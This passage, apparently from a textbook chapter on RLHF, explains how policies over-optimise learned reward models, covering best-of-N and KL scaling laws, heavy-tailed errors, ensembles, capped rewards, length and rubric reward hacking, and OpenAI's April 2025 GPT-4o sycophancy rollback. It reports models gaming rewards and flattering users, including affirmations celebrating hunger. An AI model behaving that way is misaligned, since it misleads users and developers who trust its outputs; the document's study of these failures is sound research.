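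In a hypothetical case, the starting policy gives a correct answer 99.9% of the time and a convincing overdose 0.1% of the time. Correct answers have a true reward of 0.8 and the overdose has 0. The reward model scores correct answers at exactly 0.8, but the overdose at 1. Its mean squared error on the policy's responses is only $0.001 \times 1^2 = 0.001$, and about one random pair in 500 would reveal the mistake. But a policy that fully maximises the score gives the overdose every time, for a regret of 0.8. Best-of-N shows how the loss grows:

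| N | Share of overdoses | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.79 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.29 |

A single unlucky label can create such a mistake. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, consider three options with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Labellers compare the first option with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the third option has a 27% chance of winning that one comparison. If it wins, its fitted score rises without limit above the first option's, and the trained policy settles on a worthless option. Only about one in a thousand held-out pairs drawn in the same proportions would include the third option, so the mistake would hardly affect the measured accuracy.

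Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, calculated how large the loss can be. They write $\varepsilon^2$ for the mean squared error of the reward model on the starting policy's responses. They also define a coverage number $C$, which is large when the starting policy rarely gives the responses that a better policy would give. If the better policy always gives one response, and the starting policy gives it with probability $p$, then $C = 1/p$. For any method of choosing responses, and any $C$ of at least 16 that the starting policy allows, there is a case in which

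$$\text{regret} \ge \tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $\varepsilon^2 = 0.001$ and a best response that appears once in 1,000 samples, the regret can be at least 0.25. In the overdose example, the correct answers are common, so a cautious method, such as best-of-N with a small N, loses very little. The bound matters most when the best answers are rare, which is also when developers have most to gain from optimisation. If the starting policy can never give a response that the better policy sometimes gives, $C$ is infinite. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) notes that guarantees based on a coverage number are then empty.

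Developers can lower a reward model's scores for responses that its training data barely covers. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) constructs cases in which always choosing the response with the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 in reward on average, however many labels developers collect. With a deduction for poorly covered responses, the loss shrinks towards zero as the number of labels grows. The constructed cases are worst cases, and real reward models may do better.

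### Why training can be slow under an accurate reward model

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues show that training speed also depends on how far apart the reward model places the responses that the policy is likely to give. They measure this by the reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses drawn from the policy:

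$$\text{Var}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(r(y) - r(y'))^2\bigr].$$

Suppose a policy gives answers A and B equally often. One reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank A first, but the variance of the scores is 0.16 for the first model and 0.0001 for the second. Policy-gradient algorithms, the usual reinforcement learning methods for language models, make responses more probable in proportion to how far they score above average, so the second reward model provides almost no training signal.

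Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $\text{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$, other things being equal. In the example, this minimum time is about 12 times as long for the second reward model. Multiplying its scores by 40 would remove the difference, so the experiments put all reward models on a common scale first. A reward model can still have low variance on that scale if it mostly distinguishes between responses that the policy never gives.

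They also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one, and that which of two reward models is better can depend on the starting policy. Both proofs assume a simplified policy that stores a separate number for every possible response.

The experiments used real language models, with a large public reward model as the gold reward. Razin and colleagues compressed the gaps between the gold scores without changing their order, which gave a perfectly accurate reward model with a variance of 0.11. Their five learned models had variances between 0.31 and 0.63. Training a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on the compressed scores raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on the learned models, which were less accurate. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one learned model worked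 better than the uncompressed gold reward. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off earlier under the learned models and could fall.

High variance alone isn't enough. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the gold reward did not rise as much. Accuracy also matters more for best-of-N, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always best.

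### Do benchmark scores predict the trained policy?

How well a benchmark score predicts a reward model's performance depends on how developers will use the model. Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses to prompts from seven tasks, and the results correlated strongly with the models' RewardBench 2 scores. The table compares this correlation with others, on a scale from −1 to 1.

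| Measure of the reward model | Outcome | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 score (Malik and colleagues) | Best-of-16 results | 0.87 |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs (Razin and colleagues) | Gain in gold reward after one pass | −0.51 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own pairs (Razin and colleagues) | Gain in gold reward after one pass | −0.28 |
| Reward variance (Razin and colleagues) | Gain in gold reward after one pass | 0.83 |
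| Variance and accuracy averaged (Razin and colleagues) | Gain in gold reward after one pass | 0.94 |
| Accuracy that also takes the judge's reasons into account (*R-Align*) | Results of the trained policy | 0.95 |

The negative figures don't mean that accuracy does harm, because Razin and colleagues compared only a handful of reward models, including one they had deliberately compressed, and they warn that the relationship depends on which models are compared. The 0.87 comes from models with a wide range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain, so it is less useful for choosing between two good ones.

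For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues found a much weaker link between a reward model's benchmark score and the performance of the trained policy. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy, Tülu 3, with 17 reward models and averaged its results on nine tasks. The policy started at 54.1, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data reached 60.3. The policy also reached about 60.3 with reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2, provided they matched the policy and the training prompts.

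Some of the highest-scoring reward models, built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, barely helped. Llama 3.1 Instruct shares a base model with Tülu 3 but had different later training. Results also fell when the reward model had learned from different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own policy's model family instead of downloading the reward model itself.

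Switching benchmarks doesn't solve this problem. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with the other benchmarks they tried, and *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse policies after training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) claims that its scores correlate much more strongly than those of other benchmarks with performance in both best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning. But it tests how well reward models judge whether responses suit individual users, so the result may not apply to general training.

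### What a pass on each test justifies

| Test | What a pass justifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs | Ranking responses similar to the labelled ones | Responses that only a trained policy would give |
| Calibration | Reading a score gap as a preference rate among similar labellers | Whether those labellers were right |
| The policy's own responses | Starting to train this policy | The same policy after training has changed it |
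| Controlled edits | Ruling out a strong effect of the edited features | Features that nobody thought to edit |
| Best-of-N with fresh labels | Selecting among that many responses | A larger N, or reinforcement learning |
| Short training run | Continuing with this policy, reward model and set of prompts | A much longer run |

Passing all six doesn't justify using the score as a limit, because comparisons between responses can't establish which scores are acceptable. To set a limit, developers have to label individual responses as acceptable or unacceptable and count the unacceptable ones that pass. Finding none is strong evidence only if the sample is large. If 300 accepted answers about medicines contain no overdose, the true rate could still be as high as 1% at the 95% confidence level, so a chatbot that answers 100,000 such questions might recommend an overdose in up to 1,000 of them.

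## Optimising against the learned reward, and when to stop

Developers usually optimise against a reward model with best-of-N or reinforcement learning. Best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged but generates N responses for every answer, so each answer takes about N times as much compute. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, which takes a lot of compute during training but adds none to each answer afterwards. Both methods favour responses that the reward model overrates, so developers need a measure of how far the optimisation has gone and a rule for stopping it.

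### Measuring how hard a method optimises

The usual measure is the KL divergence between the optimised policy $\pi$ and the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is the logarithm of the factor by which a response's probability has changed, averaged over the new policy's responses. If a policy draws only from the best 1% of its original responses, each of those becomes 100 times as likely, and the KL is $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats.

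For best-of-N, the KL follows from N alone. Let $u$ be the share of the starting policy's responses that score below a given response. A single draw is equally likely to land at any $u$ between 0 and 1, while the highest of N draws has the density $Nu^{N-1}$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\bigl(Nu^{N-1}\bigr)\,du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

| N | KL in nats | Same KL as drawing only from the top |
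|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 53% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.27% |
| 8,192 | 8.0 | 0.03% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.005% |

The formula assumes that no two responses tie. If a policy gives only two answers, equally often, best-of-N can't move it by more than $\log 2$, or about 0.7 nats, however large N is.

Reinforcement learning usually includes the KL penalty from the derivation of DPO, with weight $\beta$. Under the best policy, each response's probability is then proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose the starting policy gives the paracetamol answers A, B, C and D with probabilities 30%, 40%, 1% and 29%. The reward model scores them 2.0, 1.0, 2.5 and −1.0, as in the earlier example. Their true values are 1, 0.8, 0 and 0.2, so the model overrates the overdose in C.

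| Penalty $\beta$ | KL | Share of A | Share of C | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0 | 30% | 1% | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 63% | 3% | 1.62 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 79% | 7% | 1.89 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 71% | 29% | 2.14 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 17% | 83% | 2.42 | 0.17 |

At first, optimisation mostly replaces refusals and short answers with A, which is a real improvement. Once A is common, the proxy reward can rise much further only if C replaces A. The proxy reward increases in every row, so we can't tell from it that the true reward has started to fall.

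The early improvement depends on the overrated response being rare at the start. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates a similar example with five possible outputs. When the reward model overrates two rare, poor outputs, the true reward under best-of-N rises from 0.31 to about 0.68 as N increases, then falls towards 0.10. When the largest error is on an output that is already common, the true reward falls from the start.

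An error can also do harm when the best response still scores highest. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that if a poor response scores above the policy's current average, training can stall near it. The true reward then rises slowly, although the policy would eventually have found something better.

### The first scaling laws

Measuring over-optimisation with human labellers is expensive, because each measurement needs many new judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT, to label 100,000 pairs of responses. The response with the higher gold score in each pair was labelled as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each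 proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

Write $d$ for the square root of the KL. The gain in gold reward over the starting policy followed two formulas, one for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The coefficient $a$ sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $b$ sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. The two methods have different coefficients. For best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at $d = a/2b$. With illustrative values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, where the KL is 6.25 and the gain is 1.25. This KL corresponds to an N of about 1,400, so sampling more responses than that would use more compute and produce worse answers.

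Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it started with a higher gold reward, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

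The curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the response with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a sentence about tornadoes, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. A developer therefore could not find the peak by reading a handful of answers.

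Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N to reach the same gold reward, and more before it over-optimised. KL includes every change to the policy, whether or not the change affects the score. If a chatbot starts always using a name for paracetamol that it used to choose 5% of the time, that choice adds $\log 20$, or about 3 nats, of KL without altering any advice. A KL limit that works for best-of-N therefore can't be reused for reinforcement learning. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

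DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold reward and found that the reinforcement learning formula also described DPO and related methods. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL, though a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well as the formula. Correcting the training objective for length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

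Both of Gao and colleagues' formulas depend on the square root of the KL. A simple case explains why. If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the largest possible increase in the average score for a KL of $K$ is $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for any distribution, in which the best achievable gain equals the penalty coefficient times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. For normally distributed scores, this also equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, so the square-root law is better seen as a special case of the general formula, although the paper presents the formula as disproving it.

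They also measured how close real methods come to this limit on a summarising task and a safety task. Best-of-N was near the limit at every N up to 10,000. Two reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and the older proximal policy optimisation (PPO), stayed well below it even after extensive tuning. The comparison measures learned reward gained per nat, and a method that raises this reward efficiently can also start exploiting its errors sooner.

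### How many labels support how much optimisation

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

In their model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. For each prompt, a randomly chosen fraction $p$ of these responses is relevant. The starting policy picks a relevant response without information about its reward, so its expected reward is the average. Two arguments give upper bounds on the gain $\Delta$ of any policy that uses the labels.

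1. **The KL budget.** Moving a policy by $K$ nats can raise an average by only so much. For every positive $t$, a standard inequality gives $\Delta \le K/t + t\sigma^2/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$.
2. **The labels.** $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The labels carry no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of the labelled, relevant ones. The highest of that many normal draws exceeds the average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$ in expectation.

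Both limits apply, so the gain cannot exceed the smaller one. To show that a policy can come close to this limit, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which ranks them completely. For large budgets, choosing by this ranking gains about $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$, which is within a factor of $\sqrt 2$ of the limit. The gain grows in the same way with noisy labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, but more comparisons are needed before this growth appears.

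Because of the logarithm, extra labels raise the ceiling much less as the dataset grows. If 1% of responses are relevant to a prompt, increasing the number of comparisons from 300,000 to 3 million raises the ceiling from $4.2\sigma$ to $4.7\sigma$, or only 12%.

A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores. Aouad and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter chat model to generate 600 responses to each of 1,000 real user prompts, and paired them into 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. To test the proxies, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded each proxy's highest average gold reward at any N.

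In one version they drew labels at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the labels. They also tested a second optimisation method, which keeps all 8,192 responses but weights each by the exponential of its proxy score. This approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The table shows how much of the variation in the best-of-N peaks each curve accounts for ($R^2$, where 1 is a perfect fit).

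| Proxy | Labels | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | clean | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

With clean labels, the larger proxies fitted the predicted curve at 0.989 and 0.972, and exponential weighting gave similar results throughout. The data clearly rule out a gain proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but are less decisive between $\log M$ and $\sqrt{\log M}$. Results from the smallest proxy didn't distinguish the two, while those from both larger proxies fitted $\sqrt{\log M}$ better when the labels were clean.

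The good fit doesn't confirm the mechanism in the proof. In the theory, labels help only with labelled responses, but none of the test responses appeared in the training labels. The proxies did well because they generalised from similar text, which the theory represents only through the single number $p$. The gold scores also weren't quite normally distributed. On the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the distributions all leaned towards low scores.

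They advise letting $K$ grow in line with $\log(pM)$. For best-of-N, $K$ is close to $\log N - 1$, so N should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons, $M$. A team whose best N was 200 could try 2,000 after collecting ten times as many labels. This is an upper estimate, because the ranking construction supports growth only with the square root of $M$, which would give an N of about 630. The rule also can't give the first value of N, because nobody knows $p$ in advance.

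The theory also does not predict where quality begins to fall. The proof uses a proxy that scores each response by its expected gold reward given the labels, and optimising such a proxy further never lowers the expected gold reward. The formula therefore shows when further optimisation can no longer help, but whether it does harm depends on the actual reward model's errors. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and real policy training to future work, so for now the law describes selection among sampled responses using model-generated labels.

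### Why the tail of the error matters

Random error alone doesn't always make the true reward fall. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Gao and colleagues show that selecting for higher proxy scores then raises the true reward by half as much as the proxy, so the true reward keeps rising. It falls only if errors matter more among the highest scores.

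One way this can happen is that wrong answers have more widely spread scores than correct ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) works through the case in which both sets of scores are normal. Let correct answers have the higher mean, $\mu_c > \mu_w$, and wrong ones the larger standard deviation, $\sigma_w > \sigma_c$. Best-of-N helps at first, because a typical correct answer beats a typical wrong one. With enough samples, however, the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up at roughly

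$$N^{*} = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.4 for wrong ones, $N^{*}$ is about 23. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.2 instead, $N^{*}$ is about 270,000. The safe N is therefore very sensitive to the spread of the wrong answers' scores, which a developer can estimate only from labelled examples. The formula approximates the crossover, and the N that gives the highest accuracy may be somewhat different.

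The problem is worse when the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty may then give no protection.

Suppose the starting policy gives a response scoring above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, and all such scores are errors. A new policy gives these responses with probability $10/t$ and otherwise behaves as before. This raises the average proxy reward by at least about 10, whatever the value of $t$.

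| Score $t$ | Probability at the start | New probability | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.001% | 0.00015 |

The KL shrinks towards zero while the proxy gain stays the same. Almost all responses are unchanged, so the true reward does not improve. This cannot happen if the scores are normally distributed. With a standard deviation of 1, a score of 1,000 is so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL of about 5,000 nats.

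Kwa and colleagues also prove that the policy that maximises the penalised objective reaches an arbitrarily high true reward as the penalty falls, provided the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit. But errors in a real reward model are hardly independent of quality. For example, the overdose in C scores well because it reads like a good answer.

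They tested which case applies to two small open reward models. Scores for 16,000 responses from a 7-billion-parameter chat model looked roughly normally distributed, though a test on random text was ambiguous for one of the reward models. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3 for ordinary responses, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. These light-tailed scores suggest that the errors are also light-tailed, but don't prove it, and the models date from 2023.

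Limiting the score to a fixed range also rules out the catastrophic case, but it doesn't prevent ordinary over-optimisation. In the paracetamol example, the true reward collapses even though no score exceeds 2.5.

Another option is to replace the KL penalty with one that reacts more strongly to large changes in probability. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the Rényi divergence, which in its order-2 version is

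$$D_2 = \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The Rényi divergence $D_2$ averages the probability ratio before taking the logarithm, so a response that has become 10,000 times as likely counts heavily even if it is still rare. In both rows of the table above, $D_2$ is 4.6 nats. The paper proves that, for a class of heavy tails somewhat lighter than the one in the example, limiting this divergence also limits the reward a policy can gain. In its experiments with artificial heavy-tailed rewards and with deliberate attacks on the reward model, Rényi penalties kept proxy and gold rewards closer together than KL penalties did.

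### KL penalties and early stopping

With the light-tailed errors that seem typical of language reward models, a KL penalty does limit damage, mainly by limiting how far the policy moves. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty and found that the gold reward depended only on the KL the policy had reached. At a given KL, a policy trained with a penalty had a higher proxy reward than one trained without, but no higher gold reward. The penalty thus had the same effect as stopping earlier, although they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

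Lowering the penalty weight $\beta$ exponentially magnifies the reward model's errors. If the reward model overrates a response by 1 point, the optimal policy multiplies that response's probability by an extra $e^{1/\beta}$ before rescaling. This factor is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$, about 150 at $\beta = 0.2$ and 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive the resulting loss of true reward, which increases as the error grows or the penalty falls.

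Early stopping relies on fresh judgements at intervals. If people compare the current policy's responses with those of the starting policy, detecting a fall in the win rate from 60% to 57% takes about 2,000 judgements at each of the two checkpoints. A team with a small budget will therefore notice a decline only once it is large.

With best-of-N, developers choose N rather than a stopping point. *Whether or Where?* (2026) sets N using held-out responses with known outcomes, by checking whether the highest-ranked responses are really better. Developers can use one labelled pool for every N up to its size, because they can calculate what best-of-N would have returned from smaller samples of the same responses.

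*Best-of-Tails* (2026) tries to avoid using outcome labels. For each prompt, it estimates the shape of the upper tail of the proxy scores and uses the estimate to decide how strongly to favour the top-scoring responses. This saves labelling effort, but the scores alone can't show whether those responses are excellent or overrated. If all the labellers overlooked the daily limit, answers that recommend an overdose might have the same distribution of scores as correct answers.

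### Ensembles and pessimism

An ensemble combines several reward models, so that one model's error has less influence. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this in the gold-model setting that Gao and colleagues introduced. Eisenstein and colleagues later made a more guarded claim in their paper's title, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

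Monteiro Paes and colleagues analyse the simplest version, which averages the scores. They assume that each of $n$ reward models is an independent draw whose expected score for every response equals the gold reward. As $n$ grows, the true reward of the policy trained on the average then approaches that of a policy trained on the gold reward. The bound on the gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so using four times as many models halves it.

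Real reward models usually share their training data and often their base model, so their errors are correlated. If each model's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the average has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

Averaging five models with independent errors reduces the typical error to 45% of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 77%, and no number of models can bring it below 71%. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that every model learned from the labels, such as overrating the overdose in C. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave such systematic bias to future work.

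A more cautious ensemble uses the lowest score instead of the average. Suppose five models score C at 2.5, 2.4, 0.3, 2.6 and 2.2, and all five score A between 1.8 and 2.0. Only the third model learned to recognise that the dose in C is too high. The average is 2.0 for C and 1.9 for A, so averaging selects the overdose. The lowest score is 0.3 for C and 1.8 for A, so the cautious ensemble selects A. But one model can also block a good answer by mistakenly giving it a low score.

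Taking the lowest score is a form of pessimism, which means marking down responses whose quality is uncertain. In the simplest version, developers subtract an amount that shrinks with the number of relevant labels, for example 4 divided by the square root of that number. A response with a fitted score of 3 from a single comparison then drops to −1, while one with a score of 1 from 1,000 comparisons drops only to 0.87. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao analysed a deduction of this kind. Almost every free-text response is new, so developers have no such counts and have to estimate the uncertainty from, for example, disagreement within an ensemble.

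*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) builds the caution into the reward model in two steps. The first step fits the model to the comparisons as usual. The second uses the current model to select high-scoring responses from several samples, much as best-of-N does, and trains it to lower their scores while still predicting the original labels. An overrated response that no label supports loses its advantage, while a good response keeps its score if predicting the labels requires it. As with any pessimistic method, good responses unlike anything in the labels also lose their advantage. The method protects best where labels are sparse, and it doesn't correct mistakes that the labels repeat.

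### Capping each reward

A developer who knows the score at which a reward model stops tracking quality can train the policy to reach that score and go no higher. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, call this score the proxy point. They used two rewards to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward measured how closely the line matched the wording of a reference line, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. They averaged other automatic text measures to approximate true quality.

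Training policies on each reward alone made quality rise and then fall. The score at which quality peaked was that reward's proxy point. But the two rewards were correlated, so raising one also moved the other. A surface fitted to predict quality from both scores together peaked at a different pair of values, and training towards this pair worked better than training towards the two separate proxy points.

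Their most successful method keeps the policy as close as possible to its starting point while holding each reward at its proxy point $\theta_i$:

$$\min_\pi\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_i(\pi) = \theta_i \;\text{ for each reward } i,$$

where $J_i(\pi)$ is the average reward. Each reward has a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that the algorithm adjusts during training. While the average is below $\theta_i$, the weight rises and training pushes the reward up. When the average is above $\theta_i$, the weight falls and can become negative, so that training pushes the reward back down. An ordinary weighted sum has no such brake.

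This method ended with the highest quality, slightly ahead of a variant that treated the proxy points as minimums and let the intent score exceed its own. Both beat PPO with fixed weights, even though each approach, including PPO, had ten preliminary runs to find its settings. A third variant, which maximised both rewards but capped them, did worse, apparently because its training was unstable. When Moskovitz and colleagues trained for three times as long, the constrained method also kept its quality better than PPO did.

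When caps were set 10% too low, quality rose faster at first but levelled off lower, and when they were set 10% too high, the policy went past the useful range and quality suffered. A cap is also specific to one reward model and one set of prompts. Comparisons don't fix the zero point of the scores, so retraining the reward model can leave the old cap in the wrong place. The cap applies to an average, so individual responses can still score far above it.

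Finding the proxy points takes several complete runs, each long enough to over-optimise. To avoid this, Moskovitz and colleagues also tested a search that adjusts the caps within a single run, using occasional measurements of true quality. It performed well with much less total training, but sometimes ended at a pair of caps that was only locally optimal. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the original method to a single language-model reward and used the most conservative of the proxy points found in several trial runs.

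All these versions need some way to measure true quality to set the caps. The original experiment defined quality with automatic measures, so it needed no separate judgments. In a real project, people or a stronger evaluator would have to judge a sample of responses, which would introduce the same sampling error as in early stopping.

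## What the trained system exploits, and how to repair it

A cap or a KL penalty limits how far a policy moves, but not in which direction. To repair a reward model, developers need to know which behaviors increase as the policy's score rises, and whether those changes are desirable. Often the policy writes longer answers, agrees with the user more, argues more persuasively, or uses phrases that a model judge wrongly accepts.

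### Longer answers with more mistakes

Longer answers can be a real improvement or just padding. Lambert compares two answers to a question about sleeping better. The first, from an early language model, is one sentence about regular bedtimes, caffeine and a dark room. The second has headings, a numbered list for tonight and bullet points for every day, and many users would find it more useful. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which answers grew steadily longer during training through repetition and empty phrases. Optimising for length accounted for a large part of the apparent gains.

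Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, checked what the extra text contained. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a rubric for each question. A rubric is a list of criteria that a model judge checks one by one, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets. Three leading language models compared the trained policy's answers with those of the starting policy. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the starting policy on 78.4% when they judged without it. Their ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show how the answers had changed.

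| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The trained policy's answers were much longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that this imbalance caused the decline, but their evidence is correlational, and the three judges may be biased for or against long answers. A rising number of false claims per answer is a better warning sign than length alone.

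Length-controlled scoring estimates how much of a policy's advantage is due to length and removes that part. Suppose a trained policy beats its starting policy in 65% of comparisons, with answers that are 200 words longer, and that between two answers of equal quality, one that is 200 words longer wins 60% of the time. In the log-odds of the Bradley-Terry model, the policy's advantage is 0.62, and length accounts for 0.41 of it. The remaining 0.21 corresponds to a win rate of 55%.

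This correction also removes credit for length when the extra text is useful, such as a warning about other medicines that contain paracetamol. It covers only length, so a policy can still gain reward by adding headings or bullet points. In the DPO experiments described earlier, correcting the training objective for length did not stop over-optimisation.

Another repair is to train the judge to ignore style. Chen and colleagues trained their RightDiff judge on examples in which a larger model wrote the criteria. They gave that model a list of differences between the two responses but not the responses themselves, which made it harder to base criteria on length or layout. On RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs, the 8-billion-parameter RightDiff chose correctly 89.4% of the time, compared with 99.2% for a scalar model, InternLM2-7B-Reward. On RM-Bench's chat pairs, which separate style from substance,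 RightDiff scored 73.1% and the scalar model 61.7%. A judge that ignores style may therefore look worse on tests where the better answer is also better presented.

### Agreement with the user: GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of OpenAI's two accounts of what followed, reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger for a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them.

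OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and had recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

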